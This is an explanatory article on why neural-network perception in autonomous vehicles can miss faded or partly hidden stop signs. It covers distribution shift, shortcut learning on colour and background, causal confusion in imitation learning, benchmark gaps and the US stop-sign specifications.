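# Distribution shift and spurious correlations in autonomous vehicle perception: recognising faded and partly hidden stop signs

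## How does a vehicle recognise a stop sign, and what is distribution shift?

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a vehicle's software that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. Some cars use it to show the driver the current speed limit or to slow for a junction, and a driverless vehicle needs it to obey the rules of the road. Current systems use neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, in this case large numbers of labelled street images, instead of following hand-written rules. In most countries a stop sign is a red octagon with a white border and a single word. Its paint fades in the sun, and branches, snow and parked vans can cover parts of it. People can usually still recognise a faded or partly hidden sign, but a network trained mainly on clean signs may not.

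Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label, such as red paint and the label "stop sign", that holds in the training data but does not define the label. The link can fail on another road.

### From camera to brake

A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, with a stop sign at the roadside. A camera behind the windscreen records the scene many times a second. Cameras do most of the sign reading because signs are small, finely detailed and dependent on colour, as Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) mostly add evidence about position and shape. At long range, the camera captures little detail. A sign 200 metres away may cover as little as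 10 by 10 pixels, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A sign's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance, so the same sign covers about 20 by 20 pixels at 100 metres and 50 by 50 at 40 metres.

A detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names them, then processes the frame. Many systems split this job: the detector marks anything that resembles a sign, and a classifier, which assigns one label to one image, names the cropped picture. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a research system of this type for a small onboard computer. They widen each box by a fifth of its size on every side before cropping, so that the classifier also receives the sign's border, its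 mounting and a strip of background. That helps with boxes that sit slightly off the sign. It also lets the background into the decision. The classifier gives each of 41 sign classes a score, and the system picks the class with the highest one:

predicted class = the c for which P(c | x) is largest

Here x is the cropped image and P(c | x) is the model's estimate of the probability of class c given that image. The highest score, between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence. Systems usually discard detections below some threshold, which Mishra and colleagues set at 0.5. A system may therefore miss a worn sign either because the classifier assigns it the wrong class or because the detector scores it too low, at 0.45 for example, and passes nothing on.

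A single frame is rarely enough to identify a sign, so a tracker links the boxes around the same sign across frames. In Mishra and colleagues' system, the detector runs on every third frame, the tracker predicts the sign's position in between, and the label comes from a majority vote over the last five classifications. Once a label has enough votes with a high enough average confidence, the system locks it and changes it only if it finds stronger evidence. Voting can correct an error caused by one blurred frame, but it helps less with faded paint, which affects every frame.

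Some vehicles also compare what the camera finds with a stored map. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains how researchers can add a sign to such a map. They project the centre of the detected box into a lidar scan of the street, group the scan points around the place where it lands, and store the middle of that group as the sign's position, along with the sign's class. A vehicle that comes by later can find the stop sign on the map even if its own camera doesn't detect it.

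Last comes the decision to brake. Stopping distance is the distance the car covers while the system reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a,

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at a firm but ordinary 3 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h (7 to react and 32 to brake). From 100 km/h it needs about 143 metres, a distance at which the sign in Qualcomm's example covers only some 14 by 14 pixels. A system that recognises a faded sign only at 30 metres is therefore too late for an ordinary stop at either speed.

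### Who is responsible, and how engineers build the software

A missed sign is less likely to lead to a missed stop if a human driver is also watching the road. A driver assistance system helps a human driver, who remains responsible for watching the road. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), and needs no human driver under those conditions.

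Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a commercial assistance feature, relies mainly on cameras, according to its owner's manual. Map data improve its accuracy, but even the newest map lacks some stop signs, so the car may ignore a junction that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the camera. If the display shows no red stop line, the car does not slow down, and the driver has to. The manual also warns drivers never to assume that the car can see a sign because they can. This warning describes a gap between human and machine recognition, but it is a manufacturer's disclaimer and gives no failure rate.

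In a modular driving system, separate components handle sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and the system often relies heavily on detailed maps (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). An end-to-end network uses one jointly trained model to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the company's earlier hand-written driving code with such a network. The supervised version is still a driver assistance system, so an end-to-end system is not necessarily driverless.

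Modular and end-to-end systems differ mostly in how easily an engineer can diagnose a missed stop sign. A modular system keeps a list of detected objects, so an engineer can check whether the sign was on it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts this traceability among the design's main advantages. The drawback, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also notes, is that errors propagate, so if the detector misses the sign, the planner does not plan a stop. An end-to-end network might have used other cues, such as a stop line or the behaviour of cross traffic, but if it fails to stop, there may be no intermediate output to inspect.

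Commercial systems combine these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless system whose parts are trained together end to end but that still outputs explicit objects and road elements, with a separate layer that checks the planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is greatly exaggerated. Waymo sees a sharper difference. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios observes that this judgement also suits Waymo's commercial position.

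### Distribution shift, and the special case of a faded sign

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training examples come from some distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of image and label turns up. On the road the combinations come from another distribution, Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). The first says which images occur, and the second says which label is right for a given image. Covariate shift is the case in which only the first factor changes:

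P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Faded stop signs are a good example of this. Pale pink octagons with a legible "STOP" may be very rare in the training images but common on a sunny rural route. The correct label is the same in both places, and only the frequency of such signs differs.

This shift can increase the model's error even though the correct label for each image stays the same, because the model only approximates P(y | x), and training improves that approximation where there are plenty of examples. The model's average error on the road equals its average error on data like the training set, with each image reweighted by Q(x)/P(x). Suppose faded signs make up one image in a thousand in training and one in ten on the route. Each mistake on a faded sign then counts a hundred times as much towards the average. If the training data contain no faded signs, reweighting those data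 cannot estimate the error on them.

Another kind of shift, which researchers often call concept shift, changes how likely each answer is for the same image. At some junctions, a stop sign applies only to a turning lane, and traffic going straight on may proceed. Let y now stand for "this vehicle must stop". Two cropped pictures of the sign can match pixel for pixel and still need different answers, so P(y | x) changes if such junctions are more common on the road than in training. More photographs of stop signs will not solve this, since the crop does not contain the answer, but a wider view or a map that ties the sign to a lane might. Zhao and colleagues note that most traffic sign datasets label signs as isolated objects, with no link to lanes. Lazar and colleagues tried to add this link with a rule based on a sign's distance from the nearest lane and its position inside an area drawn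 from the lane map. The rule caught 89% of the signs that applied to the vehicle, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant actually applied.

The same paper measures shift in a research detector. After training on images from 14 European countries, the detector reached an average precision of 0.55 on test images from the same collection. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes well and raises few false alarms.) On Qualcomm's own images, from more than 60 countries, the score fell to 0.38, although the sensors were identical. After training on Qualcomm's data, the detector scored 0.65 on Qualcomm's images, higher than the original's 0.55 on European ones, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to harder images. Some of the drop may come from differences in how people annotated the two collections, but most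 of it appears to be shift.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Two recent surveys define spurious correlation differently, and the difference matters for stop signs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird, when most photographs of waterbirds also show water. Spurious correlations can come from the world, as this one does because waterbirds live near water, or from the way people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

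Stop signs can have both kinds of correlation. Most are red wherever you go, but a link between stop signs and brick housefronts might exist only because the camera car filmed in one town.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the term more narrowly: a spurious attribute does not predict the label, and it occurs with more than one label in the training set. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious correlation can also be perfect. The objection is a good one here. If solid red paint appeared on every stop sign in the training set and on nothing else, the narrower definition would exclude it. Yet this case is the most dangerous, because a network that treats "red" as "stop sign" would get every training image right.

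Red is part of a stop sign's official design, so a network is right to use it as one cue among several. But if the task is to recognise every stop sign that a person would recognise, red does not define the class, and a network that fails to recognise a sign when the red is missing relies on it too much.

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that depends on a spurious correlation. Not every model trained on data containing such a correlation will learn the shortcut, though training tends to favour cues that are easy to learn. Distribution shift often reveals a shortcut, because the rule works until the cue is missing. Shift can also cause errors when no shortcut is involved, as when a vehicle crosses a border and encounters a sign that was never in its training data.

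### When the evidence itself is gone

A vehicle may miss a sign because of information loss rather than a failure of the model. Information loss is damage or masking that removes the evidence, so that no observer could identify the sign from the image. *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, by Magnussen, Le and colleagues, gives the example of a speed limit sign with some of its digits covered. If only the red ring and the final zero are visible, neither a person nor a model can tell whether the limit is 50 or 80.

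A stop sign that the sun has bleached to pale pink still has its eight sides and its lettering, so passengers can read it. If the network misses the sign but detects it when an experimenter restores only the red in the image, the miss was a shortcut failure, which better training might repair. Thirumalai's remark to Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much" applies instead to the covered digits, which the vehicle has to get from another source, such as an earlier frame, another sensor or a map.

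In practice, it is hard to distinguish shortcut failures from information loss. Lazar and colleagues trained a model to grade how much of a sign is hidden, in five steps from 0% to 100%, partly to separate detector failures from signs that nobody could have detected. Their best-balanced version identified only 36% of the signs in the 75% class, and they attribute some of the difficulty to subjective human labels. A second model classifies signs as readable, unreadable or back-facing, and severe weathering is one reason a sign can be classed as unreadable. If annotators or the model mark a sign as unreadable when a driver could still read it, a shortcut failure is recorded as information loss and the detector's score improves.

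### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers usually test the model on data held back from training. This test set comes from the same distribution as the training set, so it measures performance under P, and conditions that are rare in the training set are equally rare in the test set.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 signs, of which 100 (1%) are faded. The model names all 9,900 clear signs correctly and misses every faded one. Its accuracy is 9,900/10,000, or 99%. More generally, if a share p of the signs is faded,

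accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on clear signs + p × accuracy on faded signs

On a road where one sign in five is faded, the same model's accuracy drops to 80%, with no change to the software. Another model could be right 99% of the time on both clear and faded signs. It would have the same test score as the first but be far safer on that road.

Ye and colleagues describe a measure that distinguishes the two models. It groups examples by label and attribute, such as "stop sign, faded", and reports the loss (the penalty for errors) on the worst group instead of the average loss. If we use error rate rather than loss, the first model has an average error of 1% and a worst-group error of 100%, while the second has 1% for both. The measure only works if someone has recorded which signs are faded.

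Benchmarks in this field are often narrow. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of 43 sign classes that researchers have used since 2011, contains mainly German signs. Magnussen and colleagues warn that accuracy scores rise when test images are too similar to the training images. They cite a system that scored 98.2% on German signs and 95% on Italian ones, which means its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.8% to 5%.

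Selecting images for a dataset can do the same. The Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset consists of stills from driving videos, and its makers removed frames with severe glare or motion blur. Mishra and colleagues ran three published models on every frame of the source videos, so the camera, routes and scenes stayed the same. Detection scores fell from between 90 and 94.5 out of 100 on the stills to between 60.5 and 70.5 on the full videos. Removing difficult images before a test can therefore raise scores considerably. Because blur differs from fading, the size of this drop is not a reliable guide to how models perform on worn signs.

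Even a very large test can't show how well a system recognises worn signs unless they are counted separately. Lazar and colleagues report that their full system missed 0.49% of signs across more than 2,500 hours of recorded driving. They break the figure down by time of day, road type and weather, but not by the condition of the sign. If badly faded signs made up fewer than one in 200, the system could in principle have missed all of them and still achieved that result. A separate count also needs enough examples, because a model that misses one faded sign in four will still recognise all ten signs in a test of ten about 6% of the time.

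## Why would a network learn to rely on colour or background?

A sign recognition network learns to identify stop signs from labelled images, without being given a definition of one. For each batch of training images, the software measures how far the network's confidence in the correct labels falls short of 1, then slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the shortfall. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, treats red paint, eight straight sides, the word "STOP" and a hedge behind the pole in the same way. The network comes to rely more on any of these features if it helps to separate stop signs from other signs in those images.

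*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the experimenters changed the positions, because it had learned to use location. Most people would use shape, but shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training pictures, and nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended rule.

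The same can happen with photographs. Networks trained on cows in fields often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this happens because a classifier only has to learn how to tell classes apart. A program that had to draw convincing stop signs would need to learn the border, the lettering and the proportions, but a classifier can ignore them if red alone separates the classes. A model may then treat one important attribute as the whole definition of an object.

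The cue a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss function (the formula that scores its errors) and optimisation method. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it could not easily have used location to sort the stars from the moons. It can still learn to rely on colour, because a filter can respond to red wherever it occurs.

### What a missing red costs

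A model can come to depend strongly on red even if it learns perfectly. Suppose a training set contains as many stop signs as other signs, and the model has only two cues. Red is visible on 99% of the stop signs and 5% of the others, while an octagonal outline is visible on 90% of the stop signs and 10% of the others. A model that uses colour alone classifies 99% of the stop signs and 95% of the others correctly, or 97% of all signs. A model that uses shape alone classifies 90% of all signs correctly.

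A model with both cues can add up the evidence as log-odds. Each cue contributes

ln [ P(cue | stop sign) / P(cue | other sign) ]

and a total of s corresponds to a stop probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). Adding the contributions is valid if the cues are independent within each class. The table gives them for this training set and for a second one, in which a fifth of the stop signs have lost their red.

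| What the model sees | Few faded signs in training | One stop sign in five faded |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +2.99 | +2.76 |
| No red | −4.55 | −1.52 |
| Octagon | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| No octagon | −2.20 | −2.20 |

With few faded signs in training, a clean stop sign scores 2.99 for red plus 2.20 for its octagonal shape, a total of 5.19, which corresponds to a probability above 99%. A visible octagon without red scores −4.55 + 2.20 = −2.35, or about 9%. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard the octagon without red.

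The 9% figure is correct for this training set. Out of 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 other signs, 95 of the other signs but only 9 of the stop signs show an octagon without red. Colour outweighs shape whether or not a sign is red, so shape never changes the classification. The model with both cues is right 97% of the time, the same as the model with colour alone, and a developer who compared the two scores would see no benefit from teaching the network about octagons.

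In the second training set, 20% of the stop signs have faded and no longer look red, and 1% of the rest don't look red for other reasons. The same pale octagon now scores −1.52 + 2.20 = 0.68, or 66%, so the system reports a stop sign. The system starts to report this octagon as a stop sign once just under 10% of the stop signs in training have faded.

In practice, dusk or long range can weaken colour and outline together, in which case simply adding the evidence from each counts the same problem twice. A real network can also use the lettering, which is the main reason a good model can still recognise faded signs. For a model that uses only colour and outline, the correct probability that an object is a stop sign differs between roads, because those two cues don't provide enough information to be certain.

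### Why the easiest cue tends to come first

The calculation assumes a model that weighs all its cues correctly. But a network trained by gradient descent learns cues one after another, and an early cue can hinder the learning of a later one. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, each image pushes the network's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence in the correct label. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned colour in the example above, p is about 0.95 for a red stop sign, so the push from nearly all the stop signs falls to a tenth of its original strength. Stop signs without red still push hard, but they are rare. Averaged over the whole set, the push towards learning shape falls to about a ninth of its original strength. Geirhos and colleagues make the more general point that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning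 once it has found a simple predictor.

Colour is a likely candidate for the early cue. A network can read red from a single pixel, while an octagon requires it to combine edges from several parts of the image. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for which cue grows faster at the start of training, in a simplified model where one part of the network learns the true feature and another learns the shortcut. The shortcut grows faster if and only if

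β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the signal strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the stop sign example, colour agrees with the label 97% of the time, so 2α − 1 is 0.94, and the network would learn colour faster early in training unless the shape signal were at least 94% as strong as the colour signal. With a fifth of the stop signs faded, this threshold drops to 74%. The example fits the simplified model only loosely, because the true feature in the model always agrees with the label and an octagonal outline doesn't.

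In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a stronger result and follow it through to the end of training. Each input in their setting is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, and gradient descent trains both on fresh examples at every step.

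The theorem applies when the exceptions are very rare (λ must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows). The network's accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions, because the network follows the third number instead of the XOR rule. The XOR rule would have classified every example correctly, and the network saw enough examples to learn it if the shortcut had been absent.

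The proof also shows how this happens. Early in training, both features grow geometrically at similar rates, but the shortcut gets an initial boost that is larger by a factor of about √d. In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the network is already confident about most examples, so they push the weights very little, and the growth of the true feature is exponentially suppressed. This is a rigorous version of the shrinking push in the stop sign example.

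More exceptions change the outcome. In simulations with d = 100 and a larger λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the true feature emerged after about 500 steps and that the network could eventually classify both groups correctly. For a single idealised neuron, they derive a growth rate for the true feature of

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.09 when 1% of the examples are exceptions and 0.44 when 20% are, so the true feature grows nearly five times as fast with 20% exceptions as with 1%. They have not proved this recovery for a whole network.

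LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a two-layer network with binary inputs, no repeated examples, one shortcut and one true feature, and they list all of these as limits. A sign detector has many more layers, trains on the same images repeatedly and can use dozens of cues. The theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent can lead a network to favour a shortcut over a rule that is always right. Experiments are still needed to determine how far a particular sign network does so.

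Earlier experiments had suggested that the order of learning is not strict. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial data and varied how simple and how strong the shortcut was. The networks learned the true feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or stronger, but they sometimes learned both during the same period. They also kept the shortcut after they had fully learned the true feature. A network that has learned to recognise a stop sign by its octagonal shape may therefore still respond to its red colour.

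Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would help, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that it can help under some conditions. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the length of its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors on the training labels. A more complex rule is worth using only if it saves more bits on corrections across the dataset than it adds in length, so a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature as the data grow. On a partly synthetic benchmark, their networks chose features in the order the theory predicts.

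In the stop sign example, adding shape to colour saves about 0.07 bits per image. If an octagon detector took 7,000 extra bits to describe (an invented figure), the savings would offset those bits after about 100,000 images. With a fifth of the stop signs faded, the detector would save about 0.25 bits per image and offset them after about 28,000 images. If the correlation between red and stop signs were perfect, shape would save nothing, and the extra bits would never be offset, however many such images were added. More data helps to the extent that it contains signs on which colour and label disagree.

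### Is colour spurious at all?

Regulations require stop signs to be red, and a network that ignored colour would do worse. In the example, on a road where a fifth of the stop signs have faded, a network that uses shape alone is right 90% of the time. A network that uses both shape and colour, with the weights from the table's right-hand column, is right about 92% of the time.

The table also shows that the two training sets differ mainly in how strongly missing red counts against a stop sign. That penalty shrinks by two thirds, from −4.55 in the first set to −1.52 in the second, while the evidence from visible red hardly changes, at +2.99 and +2.76. On most roads, it is sound to infer from red that something is probably a stop sign. The spurious inference is that something without red is not a stop sign. This held in the first training set only because the signs were in good condition, and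 it fails wherever the sun has bleached them. A network that depends on it treats red as necessary for a stop sign.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, remark that it is debatable whether a correlation in real data is spurious or legitimate. For example, authorities put up wildlife warnings on country roads because animals cross there, so trees behind a triangular sign are weak evidence of a wildlife warning. As with red, this correlation becomes a problem when the network can't recognise the sign without the trees.

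### An experiment with backgrounds

In photographs, backgrounds vary along with lighting, camera and the condition of the sign, so their effect is hard to isolate. Sielemann and colleagues instead rendered six synthetic datasets that differ only in how backgrounds are chosen and how much the camera varies. In three of them, each sign stands in the surroundings where German traffic regulations make it most likely. For example, a sign warning of children has an urban background and a wildlife warning has a natural one, though some signs fit both. In the other three, the program picks a background at random from the same stock of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. Each group of three has one dataset for each level of camera variation: straight on, medium (sideways rotation with a standard deviation of 13.3 degrees, plus some tilt) and high (twice as much).

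Each of the six datasets covers 82 sign classes, including the 43 in GTSRB, with 500 training and 600 test images per class, for a total of 541,200 images. The renderer also adds surface defects to the signs, and trees that shade or partly cover them.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three classifiers on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, two sizes of a modern design, and the older ResNet50. They used two methods to make saliency maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to a network's answer. Kernel SHAP blanks out many combinations of image blocks (49 here) and estimates each block's contribution from the change in the output. GradCAM uses gradients inside the network to find the regions whose features raised the score. For both methods, the researchers calculated the share of positive contributions that fell on the sign rather than the background, averaged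 over 16,400 straight-on test images with typical backgrounds.

The table shows Sielemann and colleagues' results for the straight-on camera after 100 passes through the training data. Each accuracy is the average of three training runs.

| Network | Backgrounds in training | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Accuracy, typical backgrounds | Importance on sign, Kernel SHAP | Importance on sign, GradCAM |
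|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | random | 99.83% | 99.88% | 65.9% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | typical | 99.80% | 99.89% | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | random | 99.80% | 99.85% | 63.7% | 81.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | typical | 99.75% | 99.86% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | random | 99.77% | 99.81% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| ResNet50 | typical | 99.74% | 99.83% | 73.1% | 90.4% |

Training on typical backgrounds usually made the networks use the background more. Kernel SHAP showed this in eight of nine comparisons across the camera levels, with shifts of 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and GradCAM in seven of nine, with shifts of 0.4 to 12.8 points. Using the background more helped when the test images also had typical backgrounds, where these networks beat those trained on random backgrounds in every comparison (p = 0.0001). When the test backgrounds were random, the same networks usually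 gave the worst result of the four combinations of training and test set.

The effect on accuracy is tiny. The largest drop was 0.11 percentage points, for ConvNeXt-Tiny, or about 54 more errors in 49,200 test images. The same model trained on random backgrounds lost 0.05 points between the same two test sets, so perhaps half the drop comes from what the network had learned about backgrounds. Camera angle had a larger effect. With random backgrounds in both training and testing, ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy fell from 99.84% to 99.38% when the variation in camera angle rose from medium to high.

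The effect is probably so small for two reasons. Knowing whether a scene is urban or natural gives at most one bit of information, while naming one of 82 classes takes more than six. The networks also recognised nearly all the signs from the signs themselves. The background cannot change how a network classifies a clear sign, but it might when the sign is badly faded or half hidden. Sielemann and colleagues did not report results for such signs separately, and they recommend adding rain, snow, fog and more occlusion in future tests. They also tested only classifiers, on images centred on a sign. A detector searching a whole street could depend more on the background.

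### What a saliency map can't settle

Sielemann and colleagues found that saliency maps do not reliably show whether a classifier has learned a spurious correlation, although engineers often assume it has if the map highlights the background rather than the sign. In the study's data, more attention to the background often went with slightly better accuracy, provided that the test backgrounds resembled those in training.

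A network may also have a good reason to use the background. The researchers trained further networks on signs of a single shape, so that the outline no longer helped to tell the classes apart. In ConvNeXt-Small, the share of importance on the sign rose by 4.2 percentage points for circular signs, 7.4 for triangular signs and 3.0 for rectangular signs. The researchers conclude that a network trained on a mixture of shapes uses the area around the sign because it needs the contrast with the background to recognise the outline. An octagon is visible only where the sign meets the background, so some importance outside the border may mean that the network is using shape, which is what an engineer would want for a faded stop sign.

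The two methods also give conflicting results. According to Kernel SHAP, ConvNeXt-Small relies on the sign slightly more than ConvNeXt-Tiny does (65.9% against 63.7%, with random backgrounds in training). According to GradCAM, ConvNeXt-Small relies on the sign far less than ConvNeXt-Tiny does (54.7% against 81.5%). Training ConvNeXt-Small on typical backgrounds lowered the share of attribution on the sign according to Kernel SHAP but raised it according to GradCAM.

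A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not whether the network used the colour, lettering or texture there, since the same pixels carry all three. If a network needs red to recognise a stop sign, its map could highlight only the sign and reveal no problem. Only an experiment that changes the colour alone can separate its effect from those of lettering and texture.

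### Stopping because other cars stop

A network that drives can also learn to rely on the movement of other cars. In imitation learning, engineers record camera images along with a human driver's steering and braking, then train a network to reproduce the driver's actions from the images. In busy traffic, drivers often stop at a stop sign behind another car that is stopping. The brake lights ahead then predict the driver's action about as well as the sign does, and they are easier to see. A network that learned to stop when the car ahead stops would match many of the recordings, but it would drive through the same junction without stopping when the road was empty. Traffic could also hide a failure to recognise worn signs, because the network would still stop correctly behind other cars.

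de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general problem. Their illustration is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well and is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the network has braked. The network has taken an effect of braking for its cause. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has less information and drives better.

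They reproduced this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving data better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower means better prediction). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a great deal between runs.

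When a network uses the car's past motion as an input, its own driving causes part of the distribution shift. In training, that motion comes from a human who has already noticed the sign, but on the road it comes from the network's own decisions. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), which describes a research driving network, explains that a network may learn to stop at a sign only if the car has already been slowing down. When the network drives by itself, the car has not begun to slow down, so it never stops. The project hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

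Recent papers still treat causal confusion as unsolved. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls it a persistent challenge and lists several countermeasures for end-to-end driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more cases, including driving networks that learn from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. Each case has needed its own fix or costly further help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The same paper notes that some researchers blame feedback-driven covariate shift instead. For a missed stop sign, the two explanations largely overlap, because the network's dependence on the wrong cue is what makes the shift matter.

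Benchmarks have sometimes rewarded such shortcuts. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), planners that received the car's own motion and a navigation command, but no camera images, achieved competitive scores on an earlier driving benchmark. A newer one, NAVSIM, filters out near-trivial scenes, and these planners no longer match those that use sensors. This filtering hasn't ensured that planners respond to what the cameras show. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested six released driving models on edited camera frames from 246 NAVSIM scenes with a pedestrian nearby. When the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. The median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres for every model. The models planned but did not drive, so these figures don't give a collision rate.

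Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and output a short written reason along with a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the meaning of the written reasons in four such models. The path changed little compared with how it changed when the cameras were blanked out. A model may therefore output "stopping for the stop sign" when a different cue made it stop.

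Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two publicly available research models in computer reconstructions of real streets, with stop signs inserted at junctions. Before further training, one model stopped before the line in 10% of cases and the other in none. After training on examples that targeted this failure, the rates were 90% and 67%. The researchers did not test whether the models had been relying on other cars. The models may have failed at first because the recordings they learned from contained too few stops at stop signs, or because they missed the inserted signs.

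Targeted training can also easily produce a new shortcut, as the same project shows. In a separate task, the models had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and the training set paired each scene with a copy that had the vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left out the copies, the model braked indiscriminately, which raised the share of runs without a predicted collision to 94%. A comparable check for stop signs would show a model the same junction with and without the sign, and with and without other cars.

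## What happens when a sign's colour fades?

A network that needs red to recognise a stop sign will fail only on signs that have lost that colour. How often it fails depends on how quickly a sign's materials age and how soon the road authority replaces the sign.

### What a US stop sign should look like

US road signs follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), a standard from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires stop signs to be octagonal and bars other signs from using that shape. FHWA's *Figure 2B-1. STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009) describes the stop sign as having a white border and the word "STOP" in white on red. Authorities may not add other wording to the face. They may use fluorescent red, but the colour must be even across the sign.

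A stop sign is 30 inches (76 cm) across on ordinary single-lane roads, and FHWA requires 36 inches on multi-lane roads. In Maryland's drawing *R1-1*, named after the sign's official code, the 30-inch version has letters 10 inches tall and a border three quarters of an inch wide.

These proportions make colour useful at long range. In the example from Lazar and colleagues, a sign covers about 20 by 20 pixels at 100 metres. The letters on a stop sign would then be about 7 pixels tall and the border half a pixel wide, while red would fill most of the rest. If a network could read the word only when the letters were at least 10 pixels tall (an invented figure), it could read the sign from 67 metres. A car could stop within that distance from 50 km/h but not from 100 km/h, where the stopping distance is about 143 metres. A network that must rely on the lettering because the red has gone may therefore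 recognise the sign too late.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 655* (2024) defines the permitted red in daylight using chromaticity coordinates, two numbers x and y that describe a colour separately from its brightness. Red sheeting must fall within a four-sided region with corners at (0.648, 0.351), (0.735, 0.265), (0.629, 0.281) and (0.565, 0.346). For comparison, neutral white in daylight is at about (0.313, 0.329). *Part 655* also limits the luminance factor, which is the sheeting's brightness as a percentage of a perfect white surface's. For sheeting that uses glass beads, red must be between 2.5% and 12% and white at least 27%, so letters that meet the specification are more than twice as bright as the red around them.

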